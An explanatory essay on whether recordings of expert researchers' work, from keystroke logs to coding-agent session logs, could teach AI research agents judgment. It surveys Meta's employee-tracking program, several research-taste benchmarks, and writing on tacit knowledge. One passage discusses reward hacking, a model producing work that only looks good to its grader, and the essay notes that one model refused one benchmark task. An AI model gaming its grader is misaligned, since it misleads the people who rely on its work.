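# Can process traces of expert researchers teach AI research agents judgment and taste?

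## Research agents and recordings of expert work

A research agent is a language model that plans, writes code, runs experiments and interprets results over many steps with little human help. Because a language model only produces text, a developer connects it to a program that runs the commands it writes and returns the output. The model reads the output and writes the next command. A long task can repeat this loop hundreds of times. The agent has to make many of the choices a human researcher makes, such as which experiment to run first, when to give up on an idea, and whether a surprising number is a discovery or a bug.

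Researchers use "research taste" to mean the ability to make such open-ended choices well, before anyone knows the outcome. It is unclear how a model could acquire it. One proposal is to train agents on detailed recordings of skilled researchers at work. The main alternative is to let agents attempt research many times and reward them for good results, in the hope that they learn to make good choices.

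Both ideas build on how developers already train language models. In pretraining, the model learns facts, languages and programming by predicting the next word across an enormous body of text. In imitation learning, the developer trains it on examples to predict and reproduce what a demonstrator did in each situation. In process supervision, a person or another model grades the intermediate steps the model produces. In outcome-based reinforcement, the developer rewards the final result of an attempt, such as a program that passes its tests, regardless of the steps that led to it. Recordings of experts are most naturally used as examples to imitate.

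### Kinds of process trace

A process trace is a time-ordered record of how someone did a piece of work, as opposed to the finished product. AI companies already collect both. *Meta will start tracking employees’ screens and keystrokes to train AI tools* (Roytburg, 2026) describes reports that OpenAI was asking contractors to upload real slide decks and spreadsheets from their previous jobs. Those files are products, and a spreadsheet holds the analyst's final figures but usually no record of the approaches the analyst tried and abandoned.

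Process traces vary greatly in how much they keep. Suppose a researcher training a small model sees that its error has stopped falling. She suspects that the learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the model during training) is too high, so she stops the run and starts again with a lower one. Each kind of trace preserves a different part of this episode.

Keystroke-level data is the most detailed kind, recording key presses, mouse actions and screen contents, with their times. It would contain the flat error curve on her screen, the forty seconds she spent looking at it, the key combination that stopped the run, and the digits she deleted and retyped. It also covers every application she uses, including the browser and the spreadsheet. Software can collect all this in the background, so it takes almost none of her time. But it is intrusive, because it also records anything else on the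 screen, including passwords and private messages. Video also takes a lot of storage.

Code and document histories record less detail. Programmers save successive versions of their code in a version-control system, and online editors such as Google Docs keep a history of edits. In these histories, the episode appears only as one changed number, perhaps with a short message such as "lower learning rate". The abandoned run may not appear at all, since people tend to save the versions that work. Collecting these histories takes little extra work because the software keeps them anyway, and an organization can gather old ones years later if the owners agree.

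If the researcher had given the job to a coding agent, the session log would contain her instruction ("the error has gone flat, stop this and try a lower learning rate"), every action the agent took in response, and the output of each command. The agent's software can record all this automatically, with no extra effort from her. However, people paste confidential material into these sessions, which somebody has to remove before training.

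Researchers often explain their reasoning to each other in meetings. A colleague might ask a researcher why she blamed the learning rate and not the data, and the recording would include her answer. Calls are easy to record and in-person meetings only slightly harder, but everyone present has to consent, and much of what people say makes little sense without the whiteboard they were pointing at. Spoken commentary, in which a researcher talks through her work while she does it, records her guesses as she makes them. It is also the only kind of trace here that takes a noticeable amount of the expert's working time.

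Notebooks and papers are among the least detailed records of expert work. A computational notebook combines code, results and notes in one document, and researchers often already keep one for their own use. But they also delete the dead ends, so the notebook can look more orderly than the work was. The paper reduces the whole episode to a line stating the learning rate. Papers are abundant and often free to read, but a ten-page paper can come from years of thought and include almost none of it.

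A more detailed trace is not always more informative. The keystroke recording is the most detailed trace on this list, but it doesn't include the researcher's suspicion about the learning rate. Someone watching the video would have to infer that suspicion, and several different reasons could have produced the same keystrokes.

### A proposal to record alignment researchers

In early 2023, before research agents were in common use, a software engineer proposed that alignment researchers start recording themselves doing research. Alignment research studies how to make AI systems do what people intend and how to detect when they do not. The engineer expected that future models would be able to speed up this research, and that good training data would be one of the main bottlenecks. The engineer reasoned that a dataset of people doing research ought to help train a model to do research as a person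 does. At the time, the engineer knew of nobody, in any science, who was collecting data on their own research process to train an AI.

The author thought that edit histories, screen recordings and conversations between researchers were the most promising sources. With edit histories, one simple training task is to show the model a half-finished document and have it predict what the writer will insert or delete next. Including reviewers' comments would also show the model how a researcher responds to criticism. Researchers could make these histories more useful by writing down their rough thoughts at the start of a document and refining them there, and a bot could back up the history of any document they shared with it. The author was less interested in code, reasoning that models were already learning to program and that code for alignment research looks much like other machine learning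 code.

Training on screen recordings already had a precedent in Video PreTraining, a model OpenAI had trained to play Minecraft from YouTube videos. The author expected that recording keystrokes alongside the video would make learning even easier. The general advice was to record too much rather than too little, because a developer can reduce video to text later but cannot recover data that was never saved.

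Commentary looked valuable but time-consuming. Neel Nanda, a researcher in interpretability (the study of what goes on inside neural networks), had recently filmed himself working on a small problem in a notebook. He trained a tiny model without the usual information about word order to see whether it would work out the order itself. Nanda estimated that narrating his normal work would make it take 10 to 20% longer, though he had not measured this. If his guess is right, a researcher who narrated one day in five would lose roughly 2 to 4% of the week. The author recommended doing it only occasionally, if at all.

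The author also preferred using the data to train models that imitate people, rather than models that maximize a reward, because a reward can be gamed. A model trained to win approval may learn to produce work that looks good to the grader. This is a case of reward hacking, which means scoring well on a measure of success without doing what the measure was meant to track. To the author, a model trained to do what a human would do next seemed less likely to take strange and exploitative actions, even as it became more capable. Whether imitation is safer is a separate question, and the author's view rested more on intuition than on experiments.

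The author conceded that a model that imitates people will probably level off at or below human performance. One reply was that developers could run a very large number of copies at high speed, so research might still go orders of magnitude faster. Another was that they could use imitation to bring the model as close as possible to independent research, then use limited training on human feedback to get it the rest of the way. The first reply is stronger for work that divides into parts, such as running a hundred variations of an experiment. Many copies help less with deciding which experiment is worth that effort, because copies with the same habits are likely to make the same mistake.

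Much of the proposal dealt with privacy. A store of recordings would attract hackers and let an insider do a lot of damage. If a developer publicly released a model trained on the recordings, users might get it to reveal a laboratory's unpublished work, or to simulate a researcher well enough to rehearse ways of persuading that person. The author also worried that constant recording would harm the field, since newcomers might reasonably avoid a community that seemed to expect surveillance. The author suggested making participation voluntary, limiting access to a few people, and letting researchers keep their own data until they chose to release it.

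### Meta's Model Capability Initiative

Three years later, Meta began keystroke-level recording of its own staff on quite different terms. On April 21, 2026, a Meta research scientist announced the Model Capability Initiative (MCI) in an internal memo. According to a Reuters report in Khaleej Times, *Meta to start capturing employee mouse movements, keystrokes for AI training data* (2026), the software would run on US-based employees' computers and capture mouse movements, clicks and keystrokes in work-related applications, along with occasional screenshots. Meta promised not to use the data in performance reviews.

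Meta said it wanted its models to get better at ordinary computer use, such as choosing from dropdown menus and using keyboard shortcuts, which has little to do with research taste. A spokesperson told Roytburg that agents meant to help with "everyday tasks" needed real examples of how people use computers. According to Business Standard's *Meta tried to turn employee activity into AI data. The plan backfired* (2026), the internal announcement's author wrote that AI models already "excel at research and technical skills like coding" but lacked basic computer skills.

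Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, described the effort more broadly at a staff meeting on April 30. In leaked audio that Common Dreams reported, he told employees that models "learn from watching really smart people do things". If Meta's engineers built tools and solved tasks in ways a model could learn from, he expected its coding ability to improve faster than competitors' models could, because competitors did not have thousands of strong engineers to learn from. This is much closer to learning from experts, but it still concerns how to carry out a task. Zuckerberg's coding example did not address how an expert decides which task is worth doing.

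Employees objected almost immediately. Some asked how Meta would avoid capturing health or financial information when the tool could observe them in Gmail. Andrew Bosworth, the chief technology officer, suggested that worried staff might avoid checking personal email at work and told them they could not opt out on a company laptop, according to Platformer's *The week that Meta employees became training data*. Meta excluded its European offices because privacy and labor laws there prevent this kind of tracking. In the same week, the company confirmed that it would lay off 10% of its workforce, about 8,000 people, and some employees feared that they were training their replacements.

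On May 12, employees at five or more US offices put up flyers for a petition against the program. More than 1,600 people had signed by mid-June, according to *Tech Workers Are Fighting Against Silicon Valley's AI Push* (Bansal, 2026), and the total later passed 1,800. Meta made some concessions in June, letting workers pause the recording for up to 30 minutes at a time. *Meta is scaling back its employee keystroke-tracking program after worker backlash* (Tolomia, 2026) adds that the company would let some of them opt out altogether. The petition's organizers wanted Meta to end the program.

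Meta paused the program to investigate an internal data leak. On June 22 a Meta engineer issued a security notice stating that databases of MCI material had been open to anyone inside the company, according to WIRED's *Meta Pauses Employee-Tracking Program Following Internal Data Leak*. The engineer put the number of database tables at 45,000. The contents included full prompts, transcriptions, private conversations and performance data, according to documents described in WIRED's *Meta Exposed Data Internally From Its Controversial Employee-Tracking Program*. TechSpot's *Meta hits pause on AI training project after employee data became visible* (2026) reports that Meta rated the incident at the third-highest severity level on its internal scale. The company had no indication that any employee had accessed the data improperly.

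Bosworth then acknowledged that the program had not met the standards in its own privacy review. Stephane Kasriel, a vice president who oversees AI research, told staff that the company had found the problem a week earlier and that its first fix had not worked. He made a restart conditional on confidence in "the effectiveness of our data protection controls", Futurism reported. Business Standard reported that the program was still suspended in mid-September 2026. Meta had not cancelled it, and indicated that participation would be optional if it resumed.

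Meta has not explained how it used the recordings, or whether it trained any model on them, so the episode is not evidence for or against the idea that recordings of skilled people make models more skilled. It does show that collecting keystroke-level data can cause problems even though it takes very little of anyone's working time. Meta lost staff trust and ended up with the kind of exposure that the 2023 proposal had warned about.

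### From keystrokes to session logs

Keystrokes are also becoming a less informative record of expert work, because experts are typing less of it. Google said in April 2026 that AI generated 75% of its new code, Platformer noted. The share of projects with coding-agent activity on GitHub, the main site for sharing code, has more than doubled since late 2025, according to Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026). Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, spend an average of 20 hours a week with it. A researcher who works this way types instructions in ordinary language, waits, reads what the agent has done, and types again, so a keystroke recording would contain some instructions and a lot of scrolling.

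The log of the session is more useful because it contains the researcher's instructions, corrections and interruptions, each next to the agent's action that prompted it. For example, an agent might propose to test twelve variations of a method, and the researcher might interrupt to tell it to run only two and to check the baseline first, because the baseline result looks too good. The log then contains the agent's plan, the researcher's correction and a reason for it. A recording of the same researcher working alone would show only that she checked the baseline.

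Meta's management saw value in this kind of record. The day before Meta announced MCI, Bosworth sent staff a separate memo about a future in which agents do most of the work and employees "direct, review and help them improve". In a passage quoted by Khaleej Times, he said the aim was for agents to "automatically see where we felt the need to intervene". He did not explain how the agents would be trained.

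Anthropic studied how much of the decision-making in such logs comes from people, using about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from roughly 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. A language model read each transcript, listed the meaningful decisions, and attributed each one to the user or to Claude. It sorted them into planning decisions (what to do, which approach to take, what counts as finished) and execution decisions (which files to change, what code to write, which commands to run). On average, people made about 70% of the planning decisions and only about 20% of the execution decisions.

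This division is convenient for anyone who wants to collect expert judgment, because research taste lies mostly in planning, where humans still make most of the decisions, and they do so in writing. However, the percentages give every decision equal weight, so choosing a research question counts no more than choosing a chart. The sample also covers everyone who used the tool interactively. People in the life, physical and social sciences were among the larger groups, but Anthropic did not report the split for researchers separately, and it left out automated use with no person in the conversation.

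The study also gives some indication that expertise is visible in these logs. The model rated each user's expertise at the task from how precisely they framed directions, what they asked Claude to verify, and whether they tended to correct Claude or Claude tended to correct them. It then judged whether each session was a verified success, meaning that the user achieved their goal and there was hard evidence of it, such as passing tests, saved code or the user's explicit confirmation. Novice sessions ended in verified success 15% of the time, compared with 28 to 33% for users rated intermediate or above. When something went wrong partway through, 4% of novice sessions still ended in verified success, compared with 15% of expert ones. These comparisons control for the kind of work, its estimated value, the month, the subject and whether the user worked in software.

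This is encouraging for learning from logs, but it falls well short of showing that a model could learn taste from them. A model inferred both expertise and success from the same transcript, so writing clear instructions and confirming results may raise a user's score on both. Most of the improvement came between novice and intermediate users, with only a modest gain from intermediate to expert. If that pattern holds in research, logs from the best researchers may not look very different, on these measures, from those of competent ones. Success also meant that users got what they asked for, so a well-executed experiment that was never worth running would count as a success.

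Experts also write less relative to what the agent does. In a typical novice session, each instruction led to about five actions and 600 words of output from Claude, compared with 12 actions and 3,200 words in a typical expert session. So the people whose judgment is most worth recording leave long stretches of the log in which they write nothing. This silence is hard to interpret because the researcher may have checked the agent's work and approved of it, or may not have looked.

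## What research taste is and how it is measured

Choices that call for research taste are open-ended, meaning nobody can look up or calculate the right answer in advance. One example is deciding whether a strange result is worth another week of work. Fixing a crash rarely takes much taste, because the researcher can check the fix by running the program.

These choices come up at every stage of a project. The researcher whose small model stopped improving had already chosen a problem when she decided the model was worth training. She then has to design an experiment that can distinguish a bad learning rate from bad data, for example by training on the same data at a lower rate. If the error drops by 1%, she has to interpret the result by deciding whether the change is real or just the variation she would see between two identical runs. She also has to know when to stop a hopeless run or abandon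 the project. A researcher can be good at some of these and bad at others, so a high score on one is weak evidence about the rest.

Taste depends on knowledge but is distinct from it. A researcher can learn from any machine learning textbook that a learning rate can be too high, but she still has to judge whether that is the most likely problem in her run. Taste also differs from coding skill, since a programmer can implement every experiment perfectly and still choose uninformative ones. Taste is hardest to separate from preference. A researcher's expectation that an experiment will distinguish between two explanations can be wrong, but her preference for working on images rather than text isn't right or wrong. In practice the two mix, because choosing a problem involves both predicting what will work and having a view about what matters.

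### How people acquire taste

Neel Nanda, the interpretability researcher who filmed himself at work, defines taste about as broadly and thinks people mostly learn it. He divides it into four parts. The first is intuition, the quick sense that an idea is promising or that an explanation is too simple. The second is a conceptual framework, which means understanding the field well enough to work out why an idea might fail and to check gut feelings. The third is a picture of the field as a whole, including which questions are open and what people have already tried. The fourth is enough conviction to keep going through setbacks, though Nanda warns that researchers usually develop conviction long before they have good intuitions.

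Nanda compares intuition to a neural network that starts out bad and needs a lot of training data, which arrives slowly. A researcher often finds out within hours or days whether an experiment was good, but it can take months or years to learn whether a project was worth starting. Someone who runs an experiment every working day might get 200 lessons a year in experimental design and only one or two in choosing problems. Nanda therefore expects people to get good at designing experiments well before choosing projects.

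Nanda's main suggestion for developing research taste faster is to learn from a mentor. Before asking the mentor which of two experiments to run, the student predicts the answer and the reasoning behind it, then works out the cause of any mistake. Nanda likens a mentor's answers to labeled training examples, and doing research alone to slow reinforcement learning. Developers face much the same choice with research agents. However, a student can also restate the mentor's reasoning in their own words and ask what they missed, which isn't possible with a recording.

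### Three standards of good taste

Measuring taste requires a standard for what counts as a good choice. Researchers have mainly used three: agreement with experts, success in later results, and recognition by the field.

Under the standard of agreement, a good choice is one that experienced researchers would also make. This standard can be applied before anyone has tried the idea, but it can't show that a model has better taste than the experts. Experts can also be biased. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* describes evaluations in which people who have spent months on a question judge an agent's paper on the same question. They know an AI wrote it, and they might prefer the approach they took themselves.

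Research ideas can also be judged by their later results, which are harder to dispute. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) does this for 11,488 pairs of ideas from public leaderboards, counting the idea that scored higher on the benchmark as the better one. But results exist only for ideas that somebody tried, and many good research questions have no benchmark.

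Recognition by the field can mean citations, prizes or acceptance at a conference, and some developers have trained models on publication decisions. *TastyBench* uses how quickly a paper gains citations, but says this is probably a flawed measure of taste.

These standards can conflict. Suppose a researcher spends a month checking whether a popular method beats a simple baseline, and finds that it doesn't. Colleagues might have advised against the project and few papers may cite it, but the result is correct and saves other people from building on the method. Experts can also change their minds about an idea once they see it in practice. Zhong, Xu and colleagues note in *IdeaTaste* (2026) that in experiments by Chenglei Si and colleagues, model-written ideas had an early advantage that narrowed once people carried them out.

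### Designing experiments on a fixed budget

Jaffe and Sherburn (2026), in *TasteVal*, used later results to test how well models design experiments and learn from them. They wrote eight new AI research tasks, such as choosing training data and making a model resist adversarial prompts. They keep these tasks secret so that solutions can't leak into the training of future models, but they published one task that isn't in the test. The task is to choose 500 million tokens (word fragments) of training text from a pool of about 5 billion in nine languages, so that a small model trained on the selection predicts good-quality text as accurately as possible. All nine languages count equally, but the pool has 1.47 billion tokens of Chinese and only 12 million of Zulu, so one decision is how many times to repeat the Zulu.

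The model under test describes each experiment in words, and a separate coding agent, always Claude Opus 4.8, writes and runs the code and reports the numbers without giving advice. A model therefore can't score well just by being a better programmer. Each attempt ends after 40 hours of computing on one Nvidia H100, a chip for training AI, or after 120 hours of elapsed time, whichever comes first. The model sees its scores on one set of data, but its final result comes from a separate hidden set.

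Jaffe and Sherburn also recruited 24 human experts, who directed the same coding agent under the same limits. They paid each expert to spend 4 to 16 hours reading up on the field first, and did not let them use AI to design experiments or interpret results. At least two experts attempted each task, and the best attempt became the baseline. Models usually had six attempts per task, and their scores were averaged, so the study compares a typical model attempt with the best human one.

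The main measure is the compute multiplier, which is the computing time the expert needed to reach a given score divided by the time the model needed to reach it. Two attempts rarely end with the same score, so Jaffe and Sherburn compare them at the lower of the two final scores and count the lower-scoring attempt's whole budget as its time. If the expert finishes with a score of 1 after 40 hours and the model reaches 1 after 20 hours, the model's multiplier is 40/20 = 2. If the model instead finishes at 0.8 after 40 hours, and the expert had reached 0.8 after 10 hours, its multiplier is 10/40 = 0.25. Jaffe and Sherburn average the multipliers across tasks with a geometric mean, so 4 on one task and 0.25 on another average to 1. When a model is far from the expert's level, they compare it with another model closer to its own level and convert the result.

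Claude Opus 5.5 did best, with a multiplier of 2.3 (95% interval 1.15 to 4.37), meaning it reached the same scores in less than half the time on the same chip. The interval is wide mainly because a model's multiplier often varies by orders of magnitude between tasks, so the average depends heavily on which tasks are in the test. Opus 5.5 refused to do one of the eight tasks, but leaving that task out for everyone barely changes its score. An attempt by Opus 5.5 cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for an expert.

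How fast models are improving depends on the measure. The compute multiplier of the leading models has doubled every 3.0 months since December 2025. Their final scores relative to the expert's, ignoring how long they took, have doubled only every 14.6 months since 2023, with no clear sign of acceleration. Opus 5.5 improved on a deliberately weak solution by only 1.14 times as much as the best expert did. Diminishing returns probably explain much of the difference between the two rates. If an expert spends the last 20 hours improving the score by a few percent, a model that is only slightly better can pass the expert's final score many hours earlier. The 2.3 figure for Opus 5.5 therefore measures how quickly it reaches a good result.

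### Whether TasteVal measures taste or optimization

A possible objection to TasteVal is that it measures optimization, meaning raising a known score by adjusting known methods. Jaffe and Sherburn partly agree. They had a model classify 540 final solutions by novelty. Many combined published methods and some changed a component, but none contained a component that was new to the literature. They also found no new components in about 1,600 other experiments from the best attempts. They attribute progress on the test mostly to "shallow and moderate optimization", and think progress may slow if further gains require new ideas.

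But the human experts did not invent anything either. Of their solutions, 72% combined published methods, 20% tuned a known recipe and 8% changed a component. Much of ordinary research takes taste because it consists of choosing which known methods to combine when there isn't time to try them all. Most solutions from the better attempts, those with multipliers above 0.5, were combinations, while most from attempts below 0.5 were tuned versions of a known recipe.

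The objection is stronger for the score itself, since researchers often have to invent their own measure of progress. Jaffe and Sherburn made versions of four tasks in which the model could not see its score or how the scoring worked. Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, and the older Opus 4.5's fell from 0.14 to 0.057. The experts had been able to see their scores, so this comparison puts the models at a disadvantage, and with only four tasks neither drop is statistically significant. Still, much of the models' performance seems to depend on having a clear score to aim at. Both models built their own tests. Opus 5.0 often looked for public datasets that resembled its guess at the hidden data, while Opus 4.5 mostly set aside some of its training data for testing, and results on that data often predicted the real score poorly.

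The transcripts also show weaknesses in interpreting results and knowing when to stop. The strongest experts began by measuring how much the score varied between identical runs, and later ignored any single improvement smaller than that variation. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment with a different random seed, so it had little basis for telling luck from progress. It also rarely gave up on an idea partway through. The best experts cancelled about 11% of the experiments they proposed, compared with under 3% for Fable 5.1 and under 1% for GPT-6 Astra. Fable 5.1's rate was lower partly because it packed several training runs into one experiment, whereas people usually changed one thing at a time.

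This may be partly habit. When Jaffe and Sherburn made Opus 5.0 keep thinking between experiments, it often wrote down numerical predictions and conditions for giving up, and it cancelled 3.4 experiments per attempt, up from 1.25. It also became an estimated 1.38 times as efficient, though the uncertainty is large enough that there may have been no gain.

Models are already fairly good at predicting the results of experiments. This matters because a researcher who can predict a result doesn't need to use computing time to get it. Jaffe and Sherburn had models predict the score of each of 1,173 past experiments from its description and the scores of earlier experiments. The best models' error was about halfway between the error from guessing that the score would stay the same and the smallest error that random variation allows.

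### Judging proposals when experts disagree

TasteVal is hard to extend to research that produces no score, including much AI safety work. The value of a safety proposal may depend on how future AI systems behave, which nobody can check yet. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) therefore measures agreement with experts. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 research proposals in response to questions. It had derived most of the questions from real proposals by safety researchers. Ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in AI safety then scored the proposals from 1 to 5, with four researchers assigned to each.

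Before any discussion, when one researcher preferred one of two proposals written for the same question, another researcher shared that preference 53% of the time, close to the 50% expected by chance. The researchers then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. After discussion, agreement with researchers from outside the pair rose to 68% for judgments held with strong confidence. Both the discussion and the restriction to confident judgments seem to have mattered, since agreement was 59% for strongly confident judgments before discussion and 49% for all judgments after it.

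For the final test, Baig and colleagues kept only strongly confident judgments in which the two scores differed by at least two points, and they limited how often any proposal could appear. This left 92 pairs, and they estimate that other researchers agree with the chosen answer on these pairs 77% of the time. The best model, Claude Fable 5, reached 60%. The other models were statistically indistinguishable from guessing, including Opus 5, whose TasteVal score was slightly above the expert baseline. Being good at running a series of experiments evidently doesn't make a model good at predicting which proposals safety researchers will prefer.

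Some of the models' errors came from the way the test presents the proposals. Models tended to favor whichever proposal better answered the question it was written for, despite instructions not to focus on this. On the 74 pairs whose proposals were written for different questions, Fable 5 scored 69%. With so few pairs, each model's score is uncertain by roughly 10 percentage points either way.

The low initial agreement is a problem for teaching a model "expert taste". To estimate its size, suppose that one proposal in every pair is better and that each researcher independently picks it with probability p. Two researchers are then both right or both wrong with probability p² + (1 − p)². Agreement of 53% implies that p is about 0.62, and agreement of 68% implies that p is 0.8. A model that perfectly copied one researcher's first impressions would choose the better proposal only about 62% of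 the time. Under these assumptions, a majority vote of 25 such researchers would be right about 90% of the time, so pooling many experts would solve most of the problem.

Some disagreements between researchers have no shared right answer. Baig and colleagues recorded the discussions and sorted the disagreements by cause. In 17% of cases one researcher had misread the proposal, and in 9% one didn't know about relevant earlier work. More readers or more time would fix many of these. Another 23% came from different expectations about facts, such as how well a technique would generalize, which later evidence might settle. But in 21% of cases the researchers weighed importance, tractability and novelty differently. Averaging their choices might produce a compromise that none of them would defend.

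The 53% may make experts look more divided than they usually are. One model wrote all the proposals and a filter removed weaker ones, so many pairs were probably close in quality. Researchers also sometimes judged proposals outside their specialty. Even so, a recording of one expert's choice is weak evidence that the choice was good. It is also unclear whether models learn the right thing from such examples. When Baig and colleagues showed models the researchers' past judgments, some models improved and others didn't. The models' explanations often relied on shortcuts, such as which techniques a particular researcher tended to like.

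### Choosing questions and designing studies

In TasteVal the problem is set in advance, and in TASTE the model only compares existing proposals. Two studies from November 2026 had models come up with their own research, and their results seem to conflict.

Hall and Myers (2026), in *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, used a benchmark called SnyderBench to test 19 models from OpenAI and Anthropic on political science. Each model saw summaries of 22 papers by James Snyder, a leading political economist who once advised Hall, and then proposed 15 studies of cause and effect in American politics. AI graders and PhD candidates then compared the proposals with condensed versions of Snyder's papers, without knowing which was which. They judged separately which design would answer its question more convincingly and which study would teach them more about something important.

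On design, GPT-4 beat Snyder's papers only 9% of the time. From January 2026 onward, nearly all the leading models beat them more than half the time. *测试揭示 AI 科研能力分化* (杨, 2026), a Chinese news summary, puts the win rate of OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra at 93%. Early models often compared states that had adopted a policy with states that hadn't, which can't rule out other differences between those states. The newer ones looked for natural experiments, in which chance or an arbitrary rule has created comparable groups. The models' research questions were much weaker than their designs. On importance, only Claude Fable 5.1 did significantly better than Snyder, and no OpenAI model won more than half of its comparisons.

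There are reasons to discount both results a little. Snyder had to find real data and finish each study, whereas a model only had to describe a plausible one. The human graders also did not consistently agree on which questions were better. Hall and Myers therefore leave open whether models lack a sense of what matters or political science has no stable standard for them to meet. They also suggest that people may value a question partly because a person came up with it, but this is hard to reconcile with their results, since the graders did not know who had written what.

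For their IdeaTaste benchmark, Zhong and colleagues gave six models access to the literature up to the end of 2025 and collected more than 90,000 proposals in four areas of computer science. They then compared the proposals with papers published in those areas in 2026. A judge model checked whether any proposal matched each paper in type of contribution, problem, motivation, approach and research plan. Matches that are rarer among the human papers count for more. In automated research, for example, about 19% of the human papers share a problem with another human paper but only 4.5% share an approach, so matching an approach counts nearly twice as much.

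Researchers rarely do quite the same thing, so Zhong and colleagues express the scores relative to how well the 2026 papers match one another. On average, models reached about 26% of that level in the literature they cited and 18% in their ideas. Making some sets of proposals up to 17 times larger helped only a little. Four of the models may have seen the 2026 papers in training, but they matched fewer human ideas than the two older models that could not have seen them. Chen, Zhao and Cohan (2026), in *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas*, also found that model ideas cluster around bridging and synthesizing existing work, while human papers spread more widely.

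According to Zhong and colleagues, models have the most difficulty getting from a problem to a concrete approach. Models matched the problems and motivations of human papers many times more often than they matched the papers' approaches. Some drop is inevitable because approaches are more specific, but for DeepSeek-V4-Flash the drop remained after allowing for this. Llama 4 Scout, the other model they examined in this detail, stayed at roughly a third of the human level throughout, so the evidence that approaches are especially difficult is mixed.

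IdeaTaste also shows that two standards, matching human ideas and earning high ratings from reviewers, can conflict. Llama 4 Scout matched the most human ideas of any model, but its proposals got the lowest average rating, 22.5 out of 100, when 11 reviewers rated a sample of documents without knowing where they came from. DeepSeek-V4-Flash matched far fewer human ideas but got the highest rating of any model, 46.9, close to the 49.5 for human papers.

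The reviewers mostly didn't think that the proposals with no human counterpart were good ideas researchers had overlooked. They put the expected success of these proposals at 47 out of 100, compared with 54 for proposals that matched a paper and 71 for the human papers. The comparison probably favors people somewhat, because researchers tend to publish the ideas that worked, while the models' proposals were untested. Reviewers also guessed that 86% of the model proposals were AI-written, which may have affected their ratings.

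In SnyderBench, models produced good designs but weak questions, while in IdeaTaste they found the right problems but missed the approach. Several differences could explain this apparent conflict. SnyderBench included the most capable models from OpenAI and Anthropic, while IdeaTaste used none of the top models from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. SnyderBench's graders also judged whether a design was convincing, while IdeaTaste's matching score gives no credit for a good approach that no researcher took. Finally, finding problems that a field already works on is easier than finding one that would teach the field something important.

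### Which parts of taste current models have

The best current models are good at designing experiments when given a problem and a clear measure of success. They predict results moderately well, but they don't account carefully for random variation and are slow to abandon an idea that isn't working. Experts repeat runs to check for random variation and cancel runs when an idea isn't working, so recordings of their work could at least contain examples of both skills for models to learn from.

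Most models do poorly at choosing problems, which seems to be their weakest part of research taste. It is also the part measured least reliably, because human judges often can't agree on which questions or proposals are better. Nanda's account suggests that one reason for this disagreement is that experts get very little feedback on the problems they choose. Recordings of expert choices may therefore be least trustworthy for teaching problem choice, the part of taste that models most need to learn.

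## Tacit knowledge and the argument for learning from conduct

If experts could fully explain how they choose experiments, developers could train models on the explanations and would have little need for recordings. The case for process traces therefore depends on tacit knowledge, which is knowledge that a person uses but has not put, or cannot put, into words. The argument has four premises:

1. Research taste is largely tacit.
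2. Tacit knowledge shows in conduct, meaning in what the expert does.
3. Process traces capture the relevant conduct.
4. A model that learns to predict this conduct acquires the knowledge behind it.

Together these premises imply that training on traces would give a model research taste, but any of them could be false. A recording might show what the expert did but not the information she was acting on, or a model might learn to predict her actions from superficial patterns. Premises 3 and 4 are about recordings and trained models, so they need technical evidence. Premises 1 and 2 are about people, and researchers were studying both premises long before language models existed.

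### Knowing more than one can tell

Michael Polanyi, a physical chemist who became a philosopher, introduced the idea of tacit knowledge. His *Tacit Knowing* (1962) gives the example of a cyclist, who may ride well with no idea, or the wrong idea, of how she keeps her balance.

Polanyi explains this by distinguishing two kinds of awareness. People have focal awareness of what they are attending to and subsidiary awareness of what they rely on to attend to it. A blind man exploring with a stick attends to the objects at its tip. He relies on the pressure of the stick against his palm, but if he concentrated on his palm he would lose track of the objects. In Polanyi's view, skilled people often can't report the details of what they do because doing it well means attending to something else.

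The same applies to intellectual skills. Medical students can learn a disease's symptoms from a textbook, but Polanyi thinks this knowledge is useless until they have practiced applying it at the bedside. A researcher who glances at an error curve and feels that something is wrong may be using much the same skill as an experienced doctor.

Polanyi also cites experiments that support premise 2. Psychologists briefly showed people nonsense syllables and followed some of them with an electric shock. People soon began to anticipate the shock when they saw those syllables, but when asked to name them, they named the wrong ones. An observer could have learned more from their reactions than from their answers. However, the experimenters already knew which syllables mattered and could show them repeatedly, while research choices rarely repeat in the same form.

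Polanyi was less optimistic about learning from records of skilled movement. Motion studies, which break a skill into its component movements, were an early kind of process trace. He thought they could help with training but were always incomplete, because a learner who has mastered the separate movements still has to discover how to coordinate them. Similarly, a teacher's instructions only work if the pupil makes an intelligent effort to fill in what the teacher can't say. Premise 4 assumes that training can fill in such gaps for a model.

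### Copying the TEA laser

The sociologist Harry Collins found an example of tacit knowledge in physics laboratories. In 1970 a Canadian defense laboratory announced the TEA laser, a gas laser that worked at atmospheric pressure. The main difficulty was passing an electric discharge evenly through the gas without letting the discharge collapse into a spark. The device was fairly small and cheap, and someone who had built the simplest version could build another in a few days.

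In *The TEA Set*, Collins (1974) traced how the technique spread. In the summer of 1971 he found seven British laboratories that had built a TEA laser or were trying to, and interviewed people at each. He later interviewed people at the North American laboratories that had passed the technique to Britain. Nobody he spoke to had managed to build one from written sources alone, even with access to unpublished reports, though several had tried. Laboratories succeeded only after visits, phone calls or staff exchanges with a laboratory that had a working laser. Talking to someone who knew the details but had never built one was not enough; two attempts to learn that way failed.

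Some of this was due to secrecy. The laboratories were competing, and one scientist described answering visitors' questions truthfully without volunteering anything else. But the laboratories that had working lasers often didn't know which details mattered. One Canadian scientist realized that another group's laser worked because of the inductance of its transformer, an electrical property that people had thought insignificant. He noticed this only because of his previous experience.

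The electrodes had the opposite problem. The laboratory that supplied the design gave equations for their shape and suggested that the shape had to be very precise. One laboratory found the electrodes impossible to make. Meanwhile, another British laboratory had made working electrodes by filing them roughly to shape with templates, and an American one had successfully used lengths of aluminum banister rail. Collins estimated that sharing this information could have saved perhaps six months and £2,000.

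A video of the American laboratory would have shown anyone that banister rail was good enough. This supports premise 2, since people's actions were a better guide to the required precision than their statements. But the video would have shown the transformer without any sign that it mattered. To learn from recordings that it did, someone would probably need to see several lasers with different transformers, including some that failed.

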